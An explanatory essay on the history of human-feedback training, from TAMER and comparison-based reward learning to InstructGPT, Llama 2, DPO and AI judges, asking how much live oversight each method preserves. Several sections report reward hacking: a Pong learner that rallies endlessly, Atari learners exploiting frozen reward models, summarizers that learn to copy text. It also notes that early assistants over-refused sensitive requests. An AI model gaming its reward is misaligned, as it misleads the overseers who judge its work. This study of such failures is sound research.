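Contractors did most of the judging. They read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then took three to five seconds to compare each pair of clips. With 700 comparisons per task and no access to the true reward, which a programmer had written, simulated robots learned nearly as well as robots trained directly on that reward. Results were more uneven on seven Atari games, where people made 5,500 comparisons per game. The learner never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it outperformed a standard algorithm trained on the real score, because people rewarded it for getting closer to other cars even before it passed them.

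The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which they had no written reward. It took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their time.

Labor was cheap because people judged less than 1% of what the learner did. At the US minimum wage, five hours of labor for an Atari game cost about $36, compared with about $25 for computing. Watching 1,000 hours of play would have cost around $7,200 at the same wage. Training took only about a day, so the learner played far faster than anyone could have watched.

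Christiano and colleagues describe this as a reduction in the cost of human oversight, though only the judging became cheaper.

None of the paper's six authors had co-written the TAMER or COACH papers. They worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and wanted to bring human judgment to large reinforcement learning systems, whereas the COACH researchers had tested their method with a person standing near a robot. Others kept working on live shaping, and Deep COACH appeared two years later. The move to comparisons was therefore partly a change in who did the research and what they wanted to train. Christiano later co-wrote the three OpenAI papers that extended the method from games to summaries and then to general instructions.

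### Why OpenAI turned to batches

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The researchers trained it to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Labelers working through the data company Scale AI chose the best of four outputs, because this let them judge several answers after reading the article or post once. About 5,000 choices were enough for each style, and the researchers collected up to 60,000 for summaries.

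They gathered the judgments for their main summary models while the models were training. The software kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for labelers, paused training whenever the answers fell behind schedule, and retrained the reward model 19 times along the way. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that this had been necessary for the best summaries, though not for the simpler style tasks, but they gave three reasons for not wanting to do it again:

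- The software was complicated. One system had to collect judgments, train the reward model and train the language model at the same time. It was slow to develop, and a bug in any part broke the whole run.
- Experiments were hard to debug. Researchers couldn't easily change one part and test it alone, so they often switched to offline training to find a fault and then switched back.
- Quality control couldn't keep up. By the time Scale identified a poor labeler, some of that person's answers might already have shaped the reward model. The researchers often noticed a drop in quality only after a training run had ended.

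Live collection also undermined one of the usual checks on labelers. Scale mixed in test questions on which several trusted labelers had already agreed. The outputs in these questions came from the original GPT-2, so at first they looked like the ones in the real questions. As training changed the model, its outputs stopped resembling those in the tests, so labelers could in principle tell which questions were tests.

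The summarization model trained on 60,000 choices mostly copied whole sentences, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Labelers preferred its summaries to ones written by people in 96% of the Reddit comparisons and 84% of the news comparisons. Copying did keep the summaries truthful, and the researchers judged 29 out of 30 news summaries accurate. But they had wanted good summaries, and they suspected that some labelers were checking mainly for copied text because that was quick. They partly blamed the live setup for their failure to catch this. Labelers gave fresh judgments throughout training, but those judgments still taught the model to copy because the labelers were applying a different standard from the researchers.

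Ziegler and colleagues proposed batches as a middle ground. The developer collects judgments on the current model's outputs, trains a reward model on them, and freezes it. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model against the reward model, collects another batch from the new model, and repeats the cycle. Labelers can take longer over each batch, and the developer can check their answers before using them for training.

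This arrangement leaves labelers out while the language model is changing. That was a problem even with live collection. In one of the 2019 runs, a bug reversed the reward while the researchers were asleep, and labelers had no way to halt the training.

### More contact with labelers

Several of the same researchers tried again with Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). They moved entirely to large batches, retrained their models on all the judgments they had accumulated, and spent far more time with the people judging.

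New labelers went through paid training, and for some pairs they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They could ask questions in a shared chat room, come to office hours and sometimes discuss disagreements on a video call. The researchers paid by the hour rather than by the comparison, which removed one reason to rush. They also kept the best labelers throughout the project and dismissed the worst.

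The task forced labelers to slow down. Before seeing the original post, each labeler wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were.

On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 percentage points), while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). The margins of error overlap, so labelers may not have agreed with researchers any more often than researchers agreed with each other. Agreement also varied with the difficulty of the pair. Across all the training data, labelers agreed with researchers about 73% of the time. When researchers discussed a comparison with each other first, their agreement rose to about 95%.

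In the 2019 project, researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with labelers only about 40%. Both groups chose among four outputs, so guessing would produce 25% agreement, compared with 50% for two outputs. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement, the researchers' agreement with each other hardly changed, from about 0.47 in 2019 to 0.46 in 2020. Their agreement with labelers rose from about 0.2 to 0.54.

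That is a big improvement, but it can't be credited to batching alone. Stiennon and colleagues changed the schedule, the training, the instructions and the judging task together, and never tested the changes separately. A developer could presumably train labelers just as carefully and still collect their judgments live. Batching did provide time to find mistakes and discuss them before the next round.

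It is also unclear how much strict filtering helped. When the researchers removed the labelers who agreed with them least, the reward model didn't improve. Removing answers that labelers were unsure about made it worse.

But the resulting summaries were much better. A model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) beat the human-written summaries in 61% of comparisons, while a model about ten times larger that had only learned to imitate such summaries beat them in 43%. This took thousands of hours of labelers' time, compared with at most five hours for a task in the 2017 experiments.

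### From summaries to chatbots

InstructGPT extended the process from summaries to almost any customer request. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), choosing people who had done well on a screening test that partly measured how well they could spot potentially harmful answers.

For each request, a labeler ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so one reading of the request produced many comparisons. These pairs overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled pairs from different requests together, the reward model learned the training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from each request together.

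The labelers ranked answers to about 33,000 requests. Reinforcement learning then used another 31,000 requests, for which the reward model scored every answer and people scored none. Most of the ranked answers came from models that had only learned to imitate examples, and some came from models already trained by reinforcement learning. Even so, labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

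Early in the project, Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because labelers had to guess too much about how someone would use the answer. They asked instead about things visible on the page, such as violent content or insults to a protected group. Labelers can judge such content reliably, but these questions cover only part of what an overseer would want to know.

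Meta followed a more regular schedule for Llama 2, released in 2023. Labelers wrote a request, chose between answers from two variants of the model, and marked how much better their choice was. Meta collected these judgments in weekly batches, which eventually totaled more than 1.4 million comparisons. It trained five successive versions of the chat model with human feedback. Before each round, it gathered new comparisons using the latest version, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy when the chat model starts writing differently. Lambert counts 14 stages of data collection. By this point, "offline" could mean a delay of a week or so, with labelers judging a fairly recent model.

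### Training without a separate reward model

In the same year, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a developer could train a language model directly on stored comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Their method, usually called DPO, follows from the limit developers already placed on how far training could move a model from its starting point.

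Let x be a request, y an answer, r(x, y) its reward, π(y|x) the probability that the model gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) the probability before this stage of training. Reinforcement learning usually maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

The second term penalizes the model for making an answer much more likely than it was at the start, and β sets the size of the penalty. Mathematicians already knew what the best possible policy looks like:

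π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

It takes the starting probabilities, raises those of high-reward answers, and divides by Z(x) so that they sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it very expensive even to estimate. But it is the same for two answers to the same request, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the gap between their rewards. Z(x) cancels. If A is the ratio π/π₀ for the answer that the labeler chose and B is the ratio for the rejected answer, the predicted probability of the labeler's choice is

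P = A^β / (A^β + B^β)

Before training, both ratios are 1 and P is 50%. If training triples the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with β at 0.5, P is √3 / (√3 + √0.5), or 71%. Training keeps adjusting the model to make the labelers' recorded choices more probable, and it adjusts the model most for pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round.

In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed the usual reinforcement learning method at controlling the tone of a text, summarizing, and answering single requests. It was also much simpler to run, since the model didn't have to write new answers during training.

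Stored comparisons don't have to include any answers from the model being trained, which is the important change for oversight. Rafailov and colleagues expected developers to reuse public datasets. They recommend starting from the model that wrote the answers when it is available, and they describe a workaround for when it isn't. Someone's choice between two answers from one company's model can therefore train a different organization's model long afterwards, and that person may never have seen any of the second model's output.

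Lambert recalls that DPO had little practical effect until the autumn of 2023, when developers found that it needed smaller training steps. It then spread quickly among groups that release their models openly, many of which couldn't afford the $100,000 to $1 million that a human dataset might cost. UltraFeedback, the dataset that started this spread, contained judgments made by an AI model.

### AI labelers and human contracts

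Like a human labeler, an AI labeler reads a request and two answers and picks the better one. Lambert estimated in 2026 that a human comparison costs at least about $1 and sometimes more than $10, while an AI comparison costs less than a cent.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI was the first documented large-scale use of AI judgments in this kind of training. People write a list of principles, and a model chooses the answer that fits them better. These choices then train a reward model in the usual way. More recently, developers have used rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular request. In Lambert's example, a museum curator asks for five obscure artifacts from different cultures. The rubric requires exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period, with clear descriptions. An AI judge scores new answers against the rubric while the model trains.

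An AI judge brings back some of the speed of live feedback because it can score the current model's answers at any hour. But people do most of their work beforehand, by writing principles or instructions for producing rubrics, and they may not see the answers their criteria reward.

Nobody outside the leading companies knows what share of comparisons AI models now judge. According to Lambert, models have largely replaced people in writing example answers for training. For comparisons, academic studies often find that AI judgments work about as well as human ones, but leading companies still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage. Some studies support sending the difficult cases to people and the rest to a model.

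The two kinds of labeler also tend to fail differently. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgments are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI judgments are consistent but biased. For example, models tend to prefer their own answers to those of other models. Collecting more judgments can average out random noise, but a thousand more from the same biased judge will repeat the bias. (People share biases too, such as a liking for flattery, so the rule is only approximate.)

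Companies that still buy human comparisons usually go through a data vendor. In the typical contract that Lambert describes, the two sides agree on detailed instructions, and the vendor delivers weekly batches for about six weeks. A relatively small contract costs around $500,000. The developer uses the first weeks to correct misunderstandings and expects to throw out more of the data from those weeks than from later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the comparisons should be visibly improving the model.

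Vendors schedule scarce experts, such as programmers and mathematicians, weeks ahead. A developer whose new model isn't ready can't always postpone the work, so labelers may judge a model that the developer has little confidence in. Batching began as a way to simplify software and quality control, but labor contracts now help keep it in place.

### What oversight gained

Unlike live shaping, batches let a developer examine people's judgments before using them to train the learner. Stiennon and colleagues devoted 10–20% of each labeler's work to questions that other labelers also answered. They also checked whether labelers' standards changed over time. Most batches included comparisons between the same two sources of summaries, so a gradual change in how often labelers preferred one source would have shown that their standards had changed. That rate stayed about the same throughout the project.

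Stored judgments also make experiments repeatable. Christiano and colleagues could run each task three to five times with simulated feedback, but they ran it only once with human feedback. One simulated robot improved unevenly because a contractor had not kept to the usual schedule. Ziegler and colleagues warned that part of the difference they found between live and offline collection might be noise, because repeating a run with people was expensive.

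A developer can train on recorded judgments as often as it likes. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons to measure the effects of more data and larger models. Ouyang and colleagues ran a test that a single live session with one trainer doesn't allow. They divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them, and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of labelers in the held-out group 69.6% of the time. This suggests that the reward models had mostly learned standards that the labelers shared.

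Outsiders can also inspect a stored dataset if its owner publishes it. Stiennon and colleagues published 64,832 of their comparisons, so anyone can look for careless answers or odd preferences. Few developers have done the same, so batching has made audits possible mostly for the companies that own the data. As of 2026, Lambert knew of no open model whose developer had released all its human preference data along with the methods used to collect it. He adds that outsiders have few ways to check whether a model behaves as its labelers' instructions intended.

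Finally, batches made it practical to use many judges. A single author did all the TurtleBot training for COACH, while about 40 people labeled data for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues also hired separate labelers who had produced none of the training data. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labelers did, so the model hadn't just learned the preferences of the people who trained it.

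A project can have many labelers and still have only one person judge each comparison. Stiennon and colleagues found that a majority vote of three labelers matched the researchers' choices 77% of the time, compared with 72% for one labeler. The researchers still usually collected only one judgment per pair, because they wanted as many pairs as possible. The labelers were also far from representative of the public. Of the 21 who answered a survey, about three quarters were American or Filipino.

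Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits a model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and themselves. Cobot kept a separate policy for each user, but InstructGPT's reward model combined everyone's choices into a single score for each response. When labelers disagreed, the minority's choices only made the gap between the two responses' scores slightly smaller.

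## What exactly differs between live and offline feedback

A TAMER trainer gave feedback on what the current program had just done, chose when to give it, and saw its effect. When asked, an InstructGPT labeler ranked answers that came mostly from models other than the one being trained, and never found out what the ranking changed. Neither the trainer nor the labeler had a button to stop the system.

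"Live" and "offline" therefore each bundle together four separate properties:

- whether the judged behavior comes from the current learner
- whether the overseer sees the effect of their feedback
- what the overseer may express, and who picks the moment
- whether the overseer can stop or override the learner

### The four properties

Judged behavior is current, or "on-policy", if it comes from the version of the learner that the feedback will change, or one very close to it. The time between the behavior and the update matters less than how much the learner changes in that time. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, turns users' reactions into a new version of its model, Composer, in about five hours. The data stay fully or almost fully on-policy because Cursor updates the same version that users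 reacted to. By contrast, a labeler might take only three seconds to judge a clip of a robot, but the clip could show a version that the developer replaced last month.

An overseer sees the effect of their feedback if they observe the learner again after it has changed and can connect the change to what they did. A trainer who works alone with a learner usually does both by continuing to watch. A labeler who reads better summaries in March than in January can tell that the model improved, but not whether their own choices helped if dozens of colleagues are judging the same model.

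The signals a system accepts limit what an overseer can express. A choice between two clips, as in the 2017 experiment, carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among four carries at most two. Neither lets the overseer approve all the options and add an instruction such as "turn off the oven". People also can't comment on what they can't see. The usual reward for the simulated robots penalized large torques (twisting forces), but Christiano and colleagues dropped that penalty because torque isn't visible in a video clip.

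Their software also selected what people judged and when. It drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it showed, and it requested judgments less often as training went on, with the rate roughly halving each time the learner's total steps doubled. Ziegler and colleagues used a similar schedule for their language models. Labelers had to supply three quarters of the judgments planned for a run by its halfway point, not counting those collected before it began. A TAMER trainer, by contrast, could react whenever they noticed something.

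In *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2021), Cui, Koppol and colleagues proposed a way to analyze how different types of interaction, such as demonstrations and preferences, affect the teacher and the resulting data. They noted that researchers had seldom discussed how the types compare or how to choose between them.

The power to stop or override means that a person can keep an action from taking effect, halt the whole run, or substitute an action of their own. It doesn't have to teach the learner anything. Knox and Stone wanted TAMER's trainer to "fully control the agent's behavior", but the only human input in their algorithm is a number that expresses approval or disapproval. A trainer who dislikes where a Tetris piece is going can make similar placements less likely in future, but the piece still lands. (Someone could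 presumably quit the program, as with any software.)

In Ziegler and colleagues' online run, training paused whenever labelers fell behind their quota, regardless of what the outputs contained. This slightly resembled a power to stop training, but a labeler who saw four alarming outputs could only pick the least alarming one.

### What "online" means

Recent papers often contrast "online" with "offline" training. "Online" usually means that the judged outputs come from the current learner, or a nearly current one, whether or not a person is present.

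*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) defines online training as drawing samples from the policy and labeling them with feedback from "a learned reward model, a ground-truth verifier, etc." A verifier is a program that checks answers, for example to math problems. The "etc." includes human judges, whom the paper mentions elsewhere. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes online reinforcement learning from human feedback as the setting "where additional preference data can be collected adaptively to improve alignment". In this setting, the judge can be a human labeler or a scoring model.

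The formal definitions in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) show what the word leaves out. Let X be a request, A a set of answers, Y the judgment, and π₀ the starting policy, and read "~" as "drawn at random from". Offline, all the answers come from the starting policy:

A ~ π₀(·|X), Y ~ P\*(·|X, A)

Online, the answers in round t come from a policy πₜ, which depends on the judgments from all earlier rounds:

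Aₜ ~ πₜ(·|Xₜ), Yₜ ~ P\*(·|Xₜ, Aₜ)

Live and offline feedback differ only in where the answers come from. P\*, which gives the probability of each judgment, is the same for both and depends only on the request and the answers. Someone who has watched the model for a month is therefore as likely to prefer a given answer as someone who has never seen the model. The people who praised a bad dog for a detour and punished a good dog for the same thing don't fit this formula. It can't represent a judge who notices that the learner has changed or who wants to stop it.

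Online training may not involve a person. In *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining* (2025), an image-and-text model answers about 2,000 multiple-choice and yes/no questions several times each. Each correct answer earns 2 points and each wrong one earns 0. The paper calls the result "online preference data" and lists avoiding "costly human verification" as one of the method's advantages.

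*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) classifies the original form of reinforcement learning from human feedback as online because it trains on the current model's own answers. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage fits that description, but no labelers took part in it, so a training run can be online for the model even when the labelers' feedback is offline.

Fresh outputs don't necessarily widen what a labeler can teach, either, because a labeler can't choose an answer that the model never gives. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that online preference training is still constrained by what the learner produces.

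Earlier papers used "online" differently. Ziegler and colleagues called data collection "fully online" only if each label concerned an up-to-date policy that had already learned from almost all previous labels. The term "real time" doesn't reliably indicate human involvement either. Chen and colleagues use it for a learner's interaction with its environment, which may not include any people, and Cursor uses "real-time RL" for its five-hour cycle.

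### Anthropic's live chats

Some of the conversations Anthropic used to train an early assistant were live in almost every ordinary sense, but the assistant learned nothing during them. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked paid workers to chat with a model about any text-based task. At each turn, the model offered two replies, the worker picked the better one, and the conversation continued from that reply. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

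The researchers collected comparisons about helpfulness in three stages:

- About 44,000 came from conversations with a model that hadn't yet trained on any of these choices.
- Another 52,000 came from a setup in which that model usually wrote 16 candidate replies and a reward model picked the best ones to show. Workers' earlier choices now affected what they saw, even though the language model itself hadn't changed.
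- The last 22,000 came from models trained by reinforcement learning, which the researchers replaced about once a week for five weeks.

Bai and colleagues called the last stage "online" but acknowledged that their use of the term was unconventional, since they trained a new model each time instead of updating the same one. They also had several versions in use at once, partly because reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers less varied. A worker who picked the more polite reply had no way to find out whether that choice had made the next week's models more polite, though regular workers may well have noticed that the replies were getting better.

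Workers could see their effect on the conversation immediately, which is easy to confuse with an effect on the model. They could type whatever they liked, but only their choice between replies served as a label. If a worker wrote "that's wrong" in the next message, the complaint just became part of the conversation. Workers could also mark how strongly they preferred a reply, but the researchers discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

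The effect of limiting what people could express was clearest in a second set of conversations, in which workers tried to provoke harmful replies. The researchers asked them to pick the more harmful reply at each turn to fully explore the model's weaknesses. The workers' choices showed the model what to avoid, but not what a really good reply to a harmful request looked like. Many early models overreacted to anything remotely sensitive, for instance by recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues partly fixed this by training on a larger share of ordinary requests, and planned to have workers pick the best reply in future.

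Live contact didn't guarantee that researchers and workers shared standards. They agreed on only about 63% of choices, when guessing would give 50%. Bai and colleagues had deliberately let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves, and selected regular workers mainly for the quality of their conversations.

Bai and colleagues tested whether newer data helped by training two models on equal numbers of comparisons, one using only the first stage and the other using equal parts of all three. Workers clearly preferred the second model. The result supports collecting judgments on improved models, but a third of the mixture came from the 16-candidate setup, and the researchers thought the quality of their workers had probably risen during the project. The experiment also did not vary whether workers could see their effect on the model, say more, or stop it.

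### Eight systems compared

In the table, "the effect" means a change in the learner unless otherwise noted. The coding agent is one that the user can interrupt while it works, like Claude Code.

| System | Is the judged behavior current? | Does the overseer see the effect? | What can they express, and when? | Can they stop or override? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | Yes | Yes, within moments | Praise or criticism, at any time | No |
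| 2017 comparison method | Nearly | Partly, in later clips | A choice between two clips, when asked | No |
| OpenAI's 2019 online run | Nearly | Partly, in later outputs | The best of four outputs, when asked | No |
| OpenAI's 2020 summary batches | Partly, as new batches arrive | Hardly | A nine-point rating, when asked | No |
| Anthropic's 2022 chats | Nearly, in the last five weeks | At once in the chat, hardly in the model | Any message, but only choices count as labels | Only by rejecting a reply or leaving the chat |
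| DPO on a fixed dataset | At the start, if at all | No | A choice between two answers, when asked | No |
| Interruptible coding agent | Yes, but it usually doesn't learn from the session | At once in the run, not in the model | Anything the user can type, at any time | Yes |
| Composer, retrained on user traffic | Yes, or nearly | Hardly | Whatever Cursor infers from users' behavior | Depends on the coding tool, not the training |

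None of the eight has all four properties. TAMER lacks only a stop, and the coding agent has a stop but usually doesn't learn. The properties disappeared at different times. The 2017 method kept the judged behavior nearly current but took away the trainer's choice of when to react. Years later, training on fixed datasets removed the link between the judged behavior and the current learner.

### When interaction and learning come apart

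Some cases are hard to classify because a person interacts with one version of a system and the developer trains another. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), people asked an agent to build towers out of objects. The researchers collected 55,000 such episodes, added human feedback to the recordings, trained a reward model on that feedback, and used the model to train a new agent. They then repeated the cycle once. People made their requests live, but the judging happened later and could be done by someone else. The four questions therefore need separate answers for each person. Someone who watches an agent fail and someone who later labels the failure each have only part of what a TAMER trainer had.

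An agent may also obey a correction without learning anything lasting. Suppose a user tells a coding agent to leave the test files alone. The agent complies for the rest of the session because the instruction is now part of the text it works from. In the notation of TAMER and COACH, the user has changed the state s, while the policy π is the same as before. The next session starts without the instruction, and the agent may edit the test files again. (If the agent saves a note and reads it next time, the correction lasts longer, still without any training.)

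This is better called an intervention, meaning any human act during an agent's run that changes its course. It looks like live shaping to the user because they spoke up and the behavior changed. An intervention is enough to protect the test files today, but it won't help the next user unless the developer also trains on it.

### The argument for restoring live feedback

The case for restoring what live shaping offered depends on four premises. Each premise must hold separately for each property, because an argument that works for seeing the effect of one's feedback may not work for being able to stop.

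1. Live shaping gave overseers these properties. Evidence against this would be a live method whose trainers lacked one of them. TAMER is such a case for stopping, so a stop button for agents would be an addition more than a restoration. It may still be well worth having, but the reasons have to come from what it does for agents. Trainers who watched a learner closely and still misjudged what it had learned would count against the claim that they could see their effect.

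2. Comparison batches took the properties away. Batches that preserve one of them would count against this. Anthropic's weekly models and Meta's weekly batches for Llama 2 kept the judged behavior fairly current, so the premise is much weaker there than it is for DPO on an old dataset.

3. Losing the properties weakened oversight, and didn't only slow down teaching. The best evidence against this would be an experiment in which people with and without a property notice and correct equally many harmful actions. It would also count against the premise if developers' own monitoring caught whatever labelers could no longer catch. Better answers don't settle the matter, so it isn't enough that online training gave a model 1.3 to 1.6 times the win rate of offline training on instruction-following, as Liu and colleagues found.

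4. Developers can restore the properties for agents at a bearable cost. Evidence against this would include users who have a stop button but press it too late, corrections that make the work worse, and supervision that takes more time than the agent saves. Watching all of the 25-hour Codex run, for example, would take one person about three working days.

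## Judging the current model rather than an earlier one

A labeler's preference between two answers remains valid for those two answers. But training changes the model being trained, which may soon write answers that nobody has judged. The reward model then has to predict how people would rate them. Its predictions are usually good for answers similar to the ones people compared, but can be far off for others.

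Random errors in the reward model don't cancel out, because reinforcement learning favors behaviors whose rewards are overestimated. Suppose the reward model correctly gives the kitchen robot 2 points for breaking eggs into the bowl. The robot also tries ten unfamiliar behaviors, all worth 0 points, and the reward model's estimates for them are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the ten estimates is about 3 points on average, so the robot may well abandon the eggs and start tapping the spoon on the oven door. With a thousand unfamiliar behaviors, the highest estimate averages about 6.5.

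The predicted reward keeps rising while the behavior gets worse, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimization. Training usually limits how far the learner can move. This helps by keeping it close to outputs that people have judged, but it also limits how much the learner can improve.

### Pong without fresh comparisons

Christiano and colleagues saw this happen when they changed their 2017 method to collect every comparison at the start of training instead of throughout. One of the games they tested was Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth and score when the opponent misses. A program made all 5,000 comparisons by picking the clip with the higher game reward.

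The failure probably developed like this:

1. An untrained learner moves its paddle more or less at random. It misses most balls and rarely scores, so the clips show many lost points and very few won ones.
2. The reward model learns that missing the ball is bad. It learns little about the value of getting the ball past the opponent.
3. Reinforcement learning teaches the learner to return the ball. The better it gets, the less its games look like the clips.
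4. The learner could now start winning points, but the reward model gives it no reason to. A rally costs nothing, while winning a point earns nothing and leads to another serve, which the learner might miss. Rallying forever is the safest strategy.

Some of the learners avoided losing points but didn't score any, playing extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. Christiano and colleagues attribute this to a reward model that had captured only part of the real reward because the situations the learner encountered kept changing. What the early clips showed is an inference, though an untrained player can hardly have won many points.

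Fresh comparisons interrupt the pattern after step 3. Sooner or later the improved learner wins a point by accident, the program ranks that clip above one of a rally, and the reward model learns to reward scoring. When comparisons were spread throughout training, 3,300 were enough for the learner to play Pong about as well as one trained on the real score. The reward model for the Atari games also trained on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that new ones would carry enough weight.

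Christiano and colleagues concluded that human feedback generally has to be intertwined with training. But in both versions of this experiment, a program gave the feedback instead of a human. Human error and fatigue therefore can't explain the failure, and human attention can't explain why fresh comparisons prevented it.

A human labeler might not have noticed the endless rallies, because each clip lasted 1.7 seconds and any clip from such a rally would show a player competently hitting the ball. The instructions told contractors to judge only what they saw in the clip and not to worry about how the player got into that situation. Labelers could still have corrected the reward model by preferring clips in which the player won a point, without finding out what had gone wrong.

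### Frozen reward models

A reward model that is up to date for one learner can be out of date for another. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained learners on nine games using both comparisons and recordings of an expert player. They then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and used it to train a new learner from scratch.

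That didn't significantly help the new learner in any of the nine games, even though the reward model had already learned from judgments made throughout a successful run. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new learner did much worse than the original. Its predicted reward climbed while its actual score collapsed, because it had found loopholes in the reward model that couldn't be fixed while the model was frozen. The comparisons covered the situations that the first learner had been through, and the second encountered different ones.

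When the reward model kept training alongside the learner, new comparisons could penalize an exploit once it was common enough to appear in the clips. Ibarz and colleagues still saw scores drop for a while as predicted reward rose, especially when some labels were wrong. But they found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models, and they attribute this to "keeping a human in the training loop". However, most of their labels, apparently including those used to train the frozen reward models, came from a program that read the game score.

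In some experiments, human contractors judged clips about every six hours. The learner took roughly 1.2 million steps between these sessions, so even this feedback came in small batches. The results were similar to those with the program's labels in most games, better in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

In Pong, contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the learner sometimes let the ball go past to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, contractors penalized deaths, which the game's score doesn't, and the learner became passive. Between 5% and 10% of human labels were also mistakes, which did little damage in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge.

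Contractors could reasonably want an agent to avoid death, so a lower game score in that case doesn't prove that they judged badly. But nobody wanted a Pong player that misses the ball on purpose. Fresh judgments kept the reward model up to date with the current learner, but it still reinforced the wrong behavior because of what people had rewarded.

### Summaries that copied

In OpenAI's 2019 project, Ziegler and colleagues trained language models on equal numbers of human choices, collected either throughout training ("online") or only from the original GPT-2's outputs ("offline"). Labelers then judged which model's outputs were better.

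Online data collection made no clear difference for the two style tasks. Labelers preferred the online model's text 50% of the time when the goal was cheerfulness and 52% of the time when it was vivid description. These tasks needed very little data.

The online model did better at summarization. Labelers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts 71% of the time according to the paper's introduction, but 64% according to the results table. For news articles, the table gives 65%. Ziegler and colleagues also noticed that the offline model's summaries of Reddit posts were often inaccurate.

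Some of this advantage may be luck, since training runs varied considerably. On news, the online model scored about three points higher on ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with one written by a person, but Ziegler and colleagues say this gap could be largely noise. On Reddit posts, the two models' ROUGE scores were almost identical. The human evaluations look noisy too. A model trained on 60,000 choices about Reddit posts beat one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, and it is hard to see why more data would have made it worse.

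Because labelers worked under the same time pressure for both models, the comparison was fair in one respect but didn't test the choice developers faced between hurried judgments of the current model and careful judgments of an older one.

The online model mostly copied whole sentences, and the fast pace of data collection made this harder to catch. The original GPT-2 sometimes copied sentences, and those sentences were accurate. Labelers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none about copying, so they tended to prefer copied summaries, and training made copying more common. The researchers judged 26 of the online model's 30 Reddit summaries accurate, compared with 11 of 30 from a model that also learned from human-written summaries and paraphrased more.

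Labelers preferred the first three sentences of the source text to the trained model's summary 55% of the time for Reddit posts and 60% for news. Labelers from the same company also judged the final comparison between the online and offline models, so the online model may have won partly by matching their taste for copied text more closely.

Labelers' standards also changed. In an earlier version of the project, they rated outputs from 1 to 10, and their ratings drifted during training as they got used to the model's new outputs. A summary that received a 7 early on might have received a 5 later, so old ratings could become outdated even for outputs the model still produced. Choosing the best of four outputs avoids this problem because it doesn't require a consistent rating scale.

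### How often to refresh the outputs

Li and Yan (2025) write in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that most implementations still collect preferences only once. How much would developers gain by collecting them more often?

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, which learns directly from comparisons. A separate copy of the model wrote the answers, and the researchers varied how often they updated that copy: after every training step, every few steps, or never. For math problems, a program checked the answers. For ordinary requests, an existing reward model scored them, and the researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one.

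| When the researchers updated the copy | Accuracy on a math test | Win rate on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Never (offline) | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9% | – |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Every step (online) | 58.7% | 83.1% |

The win rates come from a GPT-4 model's judgments, and no person judged any answers during training. The last three rows differ little, so the answers don't have to come from the latest version. But updating every ten steps instead of never raised the win rate by 28 percentage points.

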